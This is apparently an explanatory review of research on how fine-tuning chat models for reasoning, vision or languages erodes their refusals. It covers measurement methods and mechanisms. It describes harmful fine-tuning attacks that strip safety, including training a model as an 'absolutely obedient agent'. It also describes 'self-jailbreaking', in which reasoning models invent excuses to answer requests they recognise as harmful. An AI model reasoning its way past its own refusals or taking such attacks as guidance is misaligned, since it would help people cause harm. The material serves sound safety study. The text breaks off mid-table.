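# Safety loss when language models are adapted for reasoning, vision or new languages

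## How refusals are trained in and how their loss is measured

A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Meta's Llama-2-Chat, is a large language model that answers requests in conversation. Developers train it to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware or a smuggling plan, by replying that it cannot help. Companies, universities and hobbyists often train the finished model further so that it reasons at greater length, reads images, speaks another language or works in a field such as medicine. Such capability adaptation can weaken the refusals even when the training data are benign, meaning that they contain no harmful requests, harmful answers or planted faults. The loss is common but not universal, and its apparent size depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

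### The order of training

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, including dangerous text. Next, in instruction tuning, developers supply example requests with good answers and adjust the weights to make similar answers likely. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to favour the preferred ones.

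Models learn to refuse in the last two stages of training, first from example answers to harmful requests and then from pairs of answers in which the refusal is preferred. This can take little data. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained base models to refuse with only 10,000 examples. Half were harmful prompts with detailed refusals, and the rest were harmless prompts that looked harmful, included to limit over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

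Capability adaptation usually starts from the finished chat model, though the different kinds resemble different earlier stages:

- Reasoning training looks like instruction tuning with very long answers. The worked solutions often come from a stronger teacher model, in which case the method is distillation.
- For vision, developers join an image encoder to the language model and train the pair on questions about pictures.
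- A new language often means a return to the first stage, with more next-word training on text in that language (continued pre-training).
- A specialism such as coding or medicine usually takes ordinary fine-tuning on examples from the field.

Any of these can change all the weights. A cheaper option is LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices.

Standard fine-tuning trains a model only to assign higher probability to the target answers in the new data. Unless those data include refusals, the training objective does not penalize a weight change that improves the model's mathematics but ruins its refusals.

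### The 2023 finding

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model less safe. They took two chat models that refused nearly all harmful requests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, and fine-tuned them on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. They also joined Llama-2-Chat to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about images. Each run made one pass through the data, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings.

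They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories in OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Benign training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
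| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ within a model because each dataset comes with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Qi and colleagues kept that prompt the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the rise. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the safety loss worse, but more passes through the data did not. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, the rate fell from 31.8% after one pass to 23.0% after five. They suggest this is probably because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful questions. They offered two possible causes for the safety loss, that new training overwrites the old refusals ("catastrophic forgetting") or that training for pure helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, but did not determine which was responsible.

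Newer models show a similar but smaller effect. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained two of them on 3,000 random Dolly examples. Harmful compliance rose from 2.1% to 12.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper used a different set of requests, so these figures are not exactly comparable with those from 2023.

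In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small Llama-3.2-1B on the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, once with the datasets' answers and once with answers the model had written itself. Safety fell far less with the model's own answers. Because the fine-tuning process was the same in both cases, this suggests that the damage comes from something new to the model in the content or format of the data.

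Some models also refuse about as reliably after fine-tuning as before, or more so. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models on benign tasks and found that harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two over the training data, then less common. Both 8-billion-parameter models finished with about the same rate of harmful answers as they had at the start. Qwen-3-4B's rate fell from a high 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school mathematics problems.

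### Harmful data are a different case

All of this differs from training on data meant to do harm. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for under 20 cents, and its harmful compliance rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. In another attack, the ten examples taught the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent", and the rate reached 87.3% after ten passes. These examples contained nothing toxic for a content filter to flag, but they were not benign.

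Emergent misalignment also involves a fault planted in training, though its effects are much broader than the fault. Fraser and colleagues recount the 2025 experiment that introduced the term, in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved on unrelated questions.

Alssum and colleagues compared the two conditions by training the same Llama-2 model on each task twice, once with clean data and once with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. When the task was classifying film reviews, harmful compliance was 6.2% with clean data and 78.3% with the harmful examples. For school mathematics, the figures were 66.0% and 76.7%, so clean data alone was enough to cause most of the damage. The 66.0% is far higher than any figure in the 2023 table. One likely reason is that this model had only the 10,000-example safety training described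 above, not the much longer training Meta gave Llama-2-Chat.

### Request sets and judges

Nearly all these numbers come from one procedure. Researchers put a fixed set of harmful requests to a model before adaptation and the same set again afterwards. A judge, usually another language model, labels each answer. The share of requests that the model answers is its harmful compliance rate, which papers also call attack success rate or harmfulness rate. A handful of request sets recur:

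- AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, which a language model wrote. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among them.
- HEx-PHI is the later name of the 330 instructions that Qi and colleagues assembled.
- StrongREJECT, from Souly and colleagues, has 313 prompts with checkable answers, so that a judge can assess whether a reply would be of any use.
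- *SORRY-Bench* (2024) spreads 440 unsafe instructions evenly over 44 topics and comes with its own judge, whose design drew on more than 7,000 human labels.
- XSTest pairs 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones with 200 that really are unsafe.
- OR-Bench collects harmless requests that sound risky, alongside a harmful set. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, used 1,319 of the former and 655 of the latter.

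Measured harmfulness can depend more on the judge than on the model. Qi and colleagues used several judges to score the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo after fine-tuning it for one pass through the Alpaca dataset. GPT-4 gave 31.8% of the answers the top harmfulness score. A search for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" found none in 44.6%, which it counted as compliance. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 1.8%, and Google's Perspective tool, which detects toxic language, flagged 0.3%. Such filters miss most harmful answers because text such as polite instructions for fraud contains no toxic language.

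Human ratings give some idea of which judges to trust. Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing), then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average. Souly and colleagues' own judge and the classifier that comes with HarmBench, another request set, were each off by only about 0.01.

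Then there is the cut-off. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with a score of 5, so an answer with explicitly prohibited content that fell short of full compliance (a 4) did not enter the rate at all. StrongREJECT avoids a single cut-off by grading usefulness:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. A rambling answer that doesn't refuse but scores 0.2 on both of the other terms gets an overall score of 0.2. A judge that looks only for refusals would count it as a complete safety failure.

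This matters especially for adapted models, because fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to write coherent replies as well as its refusals. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, the share of replies judged harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Much of that rise is probably an artefact, because they found that models trained this way gave many single-letter replies to harmful requests, which Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, often labelled unsafe. They also found that the choice of test requests could reverse the result. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked much safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on 500 plainly harmful prompts from BeaverTails.

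Small samples add noise. If a model's true compliance rate is 20%, a test with 100 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. With 440 prompts, it is just under 4 points. Intervals for a *change* in refusal also narrow as the sample grows. Those of Zhang and colleagues span roughly 12 to 20 points on 100 requests and 4 to 9 points on about 650. Results also vary between training runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed, and in the most extreme case the SORRY-Bench rate ranged from 73% to 82%. A five-point difference between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

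### Separation and threshold

Even with a perfect judge and thousands of harmful prompts, the harmful compliance rate doesn't measure how a model responds to harmless requests. If a model answers more harmful requests than it used to, we can't tell from the rate alone whether it has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or still tells them apart as well as before but refuses less of everything.

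Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates the two. Applied to refusals, it assumes that each request produces some amount of suspicion and that the model refuses when suspicion passes a threshold. Harmful requests produce more suspicion on average than harmless ones, but the two distributions overlap. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) defines sensitivity as the distance between the distributions in units of their spread, and the criterion as the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. Zhang and colleagues call these the separation and the refusal threshold.

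Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where d′ is the separation, c is the threshold, and z converts a share into a distance on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. A larger d′ means better discrimination. A larger c means a looser threshold, with fewer refusals of every kind. Since z is infinite at 0 and 1, researchers usually add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each total before taking the shares.

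An invented example shows why a test needs both harmful and harmless requests. A chat model receives 200 of each, and three different adaptations each raise the share of harmful requests it complies with from 10% to 30%.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 180 (90%) | 40 (20%) | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Adaptation A | 140 (70%) | 11 (5.5%) | 2.12 | 0.54 |
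| Adaptation B | 140 (70%) | 94 (47%) | 0.60 | −0.22 |
| Adaptation C | 140 (70%) | 40 (20%) | 1.37 | 0.16 |

Model A can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, but it has become more permissive. Its users may even prefer it, since it refuses far fewer harmless questions. Model B has the same refusal threshold as before but has lost most of its ability to tell harmful and harmless requests apart. Model C has changed in both ways, which is easy to miss because its over-refusal rate is the same as before. A test with only harmful requests would give all three models the same result.

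Rearranging the two formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c. Testing only on harmful requests measures H but not d′ or c, so a fall in H can come from a smaller d′, a larger c or both. Telling these apart requires testing on harmless requests too.

System prompts, for instance, move the threshold more consistently than they move separation. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, varied the system prompts of 13 models without any retraining. Prompts that stressed refusing gave an average c of 0.30 and prompts that stressed answering gave 0.55, with a shift in the same direction in every model. Average separation differed too, at 2.46 under the answering prompts and 2.25 under prompts that asked the model to stick to the evidence, but the direction of such differences varied from model to model, and most other pairs of prompt types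 showed no significant difference in separation. (Three of the 13, the large commercial models, faced only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual figures are rough.)

The formulas assume that suspicion varies as much among harmful requests as among harmless ones, which may not be true. The values also depend on which requests are used. A model will have a larger d′ if the harmless set consists of cooking questions than if it consists of OR-Bench's risky-sounding ones. Comparisons before and after adaptation therefore make sense only if the same two sets are used both times.

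Many studies of adapted models never test them on harmless prompts. All 330 of Qi and colleagues' test instructions were harmful, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues used XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts but not its 250 safe ones. The rise in Llama-2-Chat's rate of harmful responses from 0.3% to 16.1% after training on Alpaca could therefore mean that the model lost some of its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it could equally mean that the model only became more willing to answer.

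## Training on a stronger model's worked reasoning

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its final answer. Teaching a model to do this by trial and error takes a lot of computing, so developers often use distillation instead, training a small "student" model on solutions written by a stronger "teacher". Although most of these solutions concern mathematics, code or logic puzzles, students often refuse fewer harmful requests after training on them. The size of the change varies widely, and some students become safer.

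### How distillation works

First, the teacher answers a set of questions. For each question Q, developers store the teacher's rationale R (its worked reasoning) and its final answer A, and they may discard solutions that end in a wrong answer. They then train the student to predict the stored text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, give the standard loss, which is the quantity that training reduces:

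$$\mathcal{L}(Q,R,A) = \ell(A \mid Q \oplus R) + \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ell(r_t \mid Q \oplus R_{<t})$$

Here $r_t$ is the t-th of the rationale's N tokens, $R_{<t}$ is the part of the rationale before it, and ⊕ joins texts end to end. The function ℓ measures how poorly the student predicts a piece of text. Developers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gave to the teacher's token. Its value is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%.

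One problem in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, is to find how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. Given the question and the rationale up to "48/2 =", the student is trained by adjusting its weights to make "24" more likely as the next token. Training does the same for the other tokens in the rationale and then for the final answer, 72, which the student predicts from the question and the whole rationale.

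Every token adds its own term to the training loss, so long rationales dominate the training. The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 along with six smaller students trained from Qwen and Llama models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training set of about 800,000 examples. General requests such as writing, role-play and translation make up 22% of the examples but only about 6% of the tokens, because their answers are short. Mathematics and code make up 92% of the tokens.

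The students also missed R1's final training stage, a round of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training favours those that earn a high reward. Part of R1's reward came from a safety model, which DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. The students had no reinforcement learning, and the reasoning examples they were trained on came from a version of R1 that predated the round with the safety reward.

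### Large losses in very small models

Ma and colleagues mainly studied the two repairs named in their paper's title, but they also measured how ordinary distillation affects the safety of three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used LoRA to train each model for ten epochs on GPT-3.5 Turbo's worked reasoning for problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. To test safety, they gave each model the first 80 prompts in AdvBench and used a small guard model to label each reply safe or unsafe.

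| Model | Safe replies before | Safe replies after | Reasoning accuracy before | Reasoning accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55% | 16% | 17% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.5% | 27.5% | 5% | 47% |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 71% | 45% | 3% | 52% |

With only 80 prompts, each of these falls has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. All three are too large to be chance, but their exact sizes are uncertain. Ma and colleagues also tried two variants of distillation that treat the rationale and the answer somewhat differently, and safe replies became rarer in all six of those runs too. Under one variant, Qwen's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard slipped from 17% to 13% and its safe replies still fell to 17.5%, so the loss can't be simply a side effect of better reasoning.

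How unsafe the models were before distillation is a bigger problem than the size of the test. A chat model with ordinary safety training refuses nearly all such prompts, but these models gave unsafe replies to between 29% and 52% of them. The paper cites the base checkpoints of Qwen and Llama, which come before chat training, and this may explain the high rates.

The reasoning scores also support this interpretation. Before distillation, BLOOM got 2% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give about 25%, so it must usually have failed to produce a recognisable answer. A guard model tends to label rambling or irrelevant replies safe. Some of the measured safety loss is therefore probably a gain in coherence rather than a loss of refusals, because after distillation the models could answer questions, including harmful ones.

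### Which part of the reasoning does the damage

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty because all eight of the models it tested had already been through chat training. Four were ordinary ("dense") models and four were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned each model with LoRA and tested it before and after on a 300-instruction version of HEx-PHI. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and any score of 3 or more counted as harmful, a much lower bar than the 5 that Qi and colleagues required in 2023.

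Yan and colleagues began with three sets of mathematics problems. Training on 401 arithmetic problems with no written steps, such as 4.8903 × 3.4272, raised the harmful compliance rate by an average of 0.9 points. A set of 500 more varied problems with worked solutions raised it by 1.0 points, and GSM8K, which has more than 7,400 problems, raised it by about 5. They suggest that harder problems reduce safety more because they call for more varied reasoning, including bad habits.

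But the GSM8K runs were also longer. Three passes through GSM8K come to about 22,000 examples, compared with about 2,800 for seven passes through the sums, so the extra harm could have come from the extra training. Qwen3-4B also didn't follow the trend, as its rate rose more after the sums (12.2 points) than after GSM8K (8.7 points).

Two further experiments are more informative. In one, Yan and colleagues kept the stories from GSM8K but replaced each mathematical question with one that a model can answer by copying a phrase from the story. For instance, one new question asks what Natalia sold instead of how many clips she sold.

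In the other, they took longer solutions to GSM8K problems, this time written by a language model, and had GPT-4o-mini edit them in two ways without changing the final answers. In one version, it added low-effort reasoning, such as justifying a first guess without checking it, relying on familiar shortcuts or answering only part of the question. In the other, it removed such reasoning. The table gives the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points.

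| Model | GSM8K | Copying | Low-effort reasoning removed | Low-effort reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.7 | −2.2 | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.1 | −3.7 | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +5.8 | −0.6 | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.3 | +7.2 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +16.6 | +13.3 | +29.2 | +36.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | +0.3 | −4.8 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
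| OLMoE | −0.4 | −4.4 | −0.7 | +4.6 |
| Average | +5.27 | −0.05 | +1.8 | +14.9 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives GSM8K figures of 14.2 for Mixtral and 0.7 for Phi-3.5-MoE, which make little difference to the average. With 300 requests, a change of less than about six points in a single model could be noise. By that standard, training on GSM8K clearly harmed three of the eight models, probably harmed a fourth (Phi-3.5-mini), and left the other four about the same.

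On average, the copying data did no harm, although it should have done about as much as GSM8K if fine-tuning of any kind, or the wording of mathematical stories, weakened refusals. Six models became somewhat safer after copying, while the two from Mistral became clearly less safe. For those two, copying raised the harmful compliance rate by more than half as much as GSM8K did. But all eight models had a higher rate after GSM8K than after copying, by 3.3 to 10.9 points, and that consistency is better evidence than the averages.

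A copied answer is one short sentence, however, so this control leaves open whether the reasoning did the harm or merely the longer answers. The edited solutions help here, because the two versions were of similar length. Five of the eight models became safer after training on the version without low-effort reasoning, and two barely changed. With low-effort reasoning added, the rate went up in every model, though only trivially in OLMo-2-1B. Length alone therefore can't explain the loss. (Mixtral is again the exception, with a rise of 29 points even on the cleaned solutions.)

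Yan and colleagues also checked whether changes in writing style caused by the editing mattered more than the reasoning. They divided the data by sentence complexity, formality, word length and number of words, and repeated the training on each part. The models trained on low-effort reasoning remained 21 to 29 points more harmful than their counterparts in every case.

However, the 14.9-point rise is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary distillation, because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to add a "misbehavior style", with traits such as overconfidence and rationalising after the fact. The resulting text contains nothing harmful and its calculations are still correct, but the flaws were added deliberately, so it is not benign data. In that respect the experiment resembles the work on emergent misalignment.

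The cleaned solutions are more informative about benign training, because they suggest that a developer could avoid much of the loss by filtering the teacher's reasoning. But Yan and colleagues compared the two edited versions with each other and not with the unedited solutions, so the share of the ordinary loss that comes from low-effort reasoning is unknown.

The effect also occurs with training data outside mathematics. Yan and colleagues trained the four dense models on 2,700 puzzles from PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures (every grimpus is a zumpus, every zumpus is an impus) with no obvious connection to harmful requests. Harmful compliance on HEx-PHI rose by 5.8 points on average and by 14.1 points in Qwen3-4B. On HarmBench it rose by 10.3 points on average. OLMo-2-1B was again an exception, and its harmful compliance on HEx-PHI fell by 5.1 points.

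After training on school mathematics, Qwen3-4B became safer in the tests of Vishnubhotla and colleagues but less safe in those of Yan and colleagues, which is a reason for caution about any single figure. The two teams used different requests and judges, and probably different training settings, any of which might explain the disagreement. Neither team tested harmless requests, so the drop in safety that Yan and colleagues measured may only mean that the model became less likely to refuse requests in general.

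### DeepSeek's released students

DeepSeek released six student models produced by full-scale distillation. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared each student with the instruct (chat-trained) version of the model it was built from. They used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language test, and recorded refusals and harmful answers separately.

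| Original model | Refused, original | Refused, student | Harmful, original | Harmful, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64.1% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

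Refusals fell in four pairs, stayed the same in one and rose in one. No change exceeded five points, which is within the margin of error for a single pair on a test of this size (463 questions, judging from the percentages). Harmful answers became rarer in four pairs and rose from zero in the other two. Refusals and harmful answers can fall together because many replies are neither, such as those that discuss a loaded question without saying anything harmful.

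The change in refusal rates differed by topic, which the totals don't show. All six students refused questions about discrimination less often than the originals did, and in the 7-billion-parameter pair the rate fell from 33.0% to 23.9%. But some students refused questions involving violence, pornography and similar material more often. The Llama-3.3-70B student refused 81.2% of these questions, compared with 72.2% for the original.

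Some of the six pairs do not compare the same model before and after training. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) note in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* that DeepSeek built some of its students on base models, including the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Those students never had the refusal behavior of the instruct models in the table. These pairs therefore compare two ways of further training the same base model, and DeepSeek's way produced slightly more harmful answers.

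The 70-billion-parameter Llama student started from an instruct model, so it is the best test of whether distillation removes refusals, but the evidence on it conflicts. Zhang, Lei and colleagues found that it refused more often and gave fewer harmful answers than the original model. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used a different set of tests and found it consistently less safe than the original. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may have degraded the model's earlier safety training.

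The language of the test may explain this result. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that the Llama models had seen little Chinese in pre-training and that DeepSeek's examples, many of them in Chinese, helped them understand the risky questions. If so, the models' improved Chinese could have hidden a decline in refusals that other tests would detect.

The teacher may also have contributed. R1 shares its base model with DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, so the two differ only in their later training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of both models on 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, without the external filter that DeepSeek uses in its own service. GPT-4o classified 25.2% of R1's answers as unsafe, compared with 17.6% of V3's. The gap was widest for questions about harm to people (32.5% against 17.5%) and illegal activity (28.9% against 17.3%), and there was almost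 none for discrimination.

Distilling refusals directly from a safer teacher doesn't always help either. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), students became less safe after training on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, even though the teacher gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time. The paper's explanation is that distillation can amplify small flaws in a teacher, and that a student can copy the wording of a refusal without learning what makes a request harmful.

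### Reasoning models that refuse well

Li and colleagues ranked 32 open models by how well they withstood deliberate attack. DeepSeek's distilled models were among the weakest, but the three safest were all reasoning models from August or September 2025: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. Li and colleagues took the differences between model families to reflect how much each developer had invested in safety, and found no consistent relation between safety and size. A model that reasons at length can evidently refuse well, so the weakness of distilled models probably has more to do with what their training left out than with the reasoning itself.

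For reasoning models, the measured rate also depends on which part of the reply the judge reads. Li and colleagues gave SORRY-Bench to four models that can answer either directly or after a chain of thought. On average, 9.3% of the direct replies were unsafe. With reasoning switched on, 10.8% of the final answers were unsafe, which is hardly more. But the figure rises to 16.3% if an unsafe chain of thought also counts, because a model sometimes wrote out harmful material in its reasoning and then refused. (The reverse happens too: a model may note that a request is harmful and then write itself a reason to answer, which researchers call self-jailbreaking.)

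The effect of reasoning on the safety of final answers varied by model. The share of unsafe answers rose from 7.0% to 13.3% in Qwen3-32B but fell from 14.9% to 9.1% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

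## Why models answer requests they recognise as harmful

A reasoning model sometimes notes in its chain of thought that a request is illegal or dangerous, and then answers it anyway. This suggests that training on mathematics or code has not simply erased what the model had learned about harm. Several teams have therefore looked for the fault between recognising that a request is harmful and deciding to refuse it. They have fairly good evidence that a model can recognise harm without refusing, but they agree less on why this happens.

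### Excuses in the chain of thought

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested nine open models that developers had trained to reason on mathematics, code, science questions or puzzles. When they asked one of these, s1.1-7B, for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, it reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this, and then gave the strategy. In other cases the model supposed in its chain of thought that the question was hypothetical, that it was for a story or a class, or that the act might be legal somewhere. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model writes the kind of excuse that a user would normally have to supply. The excuses also worked as ordinary jailbreaks when Yong and Bach added them to harmful prompts, producing harmful answers from the original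 Qwen chat model and from models of other families.

The nine models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. Each received the 313 StrongREJECT prompts and a fixed 500 tokens of reasoning. GPT-5 rated each final answer, without the reasoning, from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as harmful. This standard is loose, because an answer can score 2 for a single non-trivial detail or some vague guidance. By this standard, harmful compliance was below 5% in the models before reasoning training and between 60% and 95% afterwards.

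Not all nine comparisons test the same model before and after training. Nvidia, for example, trained its Nemotron model from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, but Yong and Bach compared it with an ordinary Qwen chat model. The s1.1 models offer a cleaner comparison because their developers started from Qwen2.5 chat models, which are good at refusing harmful requests, and trained them on only 1,000 worked solutions. After this training, s1.1-7B answered 80.2% of the harmful prompts.

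GPT-5 also searched the chains of thought for excuses. In a test on 250 chains that Yong and Bach had labelled by hand, 93.9% of the chains it flagged contained an excuse, and it flagged 93.0% of the chains that contained one. An excuse preceded 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. Self-jailbreaking is therefore a common route to a harmful answer, but in every model at least 40% of the harmful answers had no detected excuse before them.

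The models probably did not copy their excuses from the training examples. Yong and Bach searched the s1.1 training data for the most common phrases in these excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none of them.

In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the chain of thought also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach then asked the models directly whether each of the 313 prompts was safe or unsafe, and the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. Every prompt was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100% on this second test. The chains of thought are better evidence, because the models mentioned the harm there without being asked.

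### Recognition and refusal inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To look for a direction in the space of activations along which a property varies, researchers average the activations for texts that have the property and subtract the average for texts that lack it. The projection of a new activation onto this direction measures how strongly the property is present. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, to test whether it affects the output.

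Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used this method on ordinary chat models. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. After the formatting that closes the user's turn, the activations clustered by whether the model would refuse.

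Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to harmless requests, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When they also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness signal hardly changed. *HARC* (2026) reports the same separation.

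A model can therefore stop refusing without losing its representation of harm. To see whether this had happened in s1.1-7B, Yong and Bach extracted two directions from the activations of the Qwen chat model it was built on. They found the direction for compliance by asking that model safety-related questions under system prompts to always help or always decline, and comparing the activations. They found the direction for perceived harmfulness in the same way, using system prompts to label requests unsafe or safe. The two directions had an average cosine of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

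At the end of a StrongREJECT prompt, before any reasoning, the activations of s1.1-7B projected strongly towards compliance, while those of the original Qwen model projected strongly away from it. Reasoning training had evidently made the model more inclined to answer even before it wrote an excuse, which may explain some of the harmful answers that contained no excuse.

Excuses added to the effect. In 102 hand-labelled cases, the compliance projection rose by an average of 3.1 after an excuse, and perceived harmfulness fell by 2.9 (the units are meaningful only for comparison). As a control, Yong and Bach returned to the same point in each chain and had the model rewrite the sentence until it no longer contained an excuse. The compliance projection then changed by −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1, both within the margin of error. Since the preceding text was identical, the shift must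 have come from the sentence itself.

They also steered s1.1-7B back towards perceived harmfulness immediately after an excuse. Without steering, about 90% of the answers outlined how to carry out the request, and the model refused more often as the steering got stronger. A stronger harm signal can therefore restore refusal. This doesn't show that a weak signal caused the harmful answers, because the same kind of steering also makes models refuse harmless requests.

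It is less certain that s1.1-7B represented the prompts as harmful before it began to reason, because the result depended on how Yong and Bach constructed the harmfulness direction. The prompts fell on the safe side with activations from the model's replies, but far on the unsafe side with activations from the prompts themselves. With both methods, measured harmfulness dropped after the model made an excuse.

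An excuse in the reasoning is also not enough to produce a harmful answer. When Yong and Bach retrained the model with a little safety data (as few as 50 examples were enough), it refused most harmful requests, yet about 37% of its safe replies still had an excuse in the reasoning. The retrained model's compliance projection was lower than that of s1.1-7B. Excuses may therefore lead to harmful answers mainly in models that training has already made more compliant.

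If a model still recognises harmful requests and has only become more likely to answer, its refusal threshold has loosened, but it may still separate harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before. Yong and Bach tested refusals only on harmful prompts, so they can't confirm this.

### Switching the reasoning off

Qwen3 models can run with reasoning turned on or off, so the effect of reasoning can be tested directly on the same weights. Yan and colleagues ran four of these models both ways. The table gives the models' harmful compliance on HEx-PHI and HarmBench.

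| Model | HEx-PHI, off | HEx-PHI, on | HarmBench, off | HarmBench, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% | 13.5% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% | 4.5% | 30.2% |
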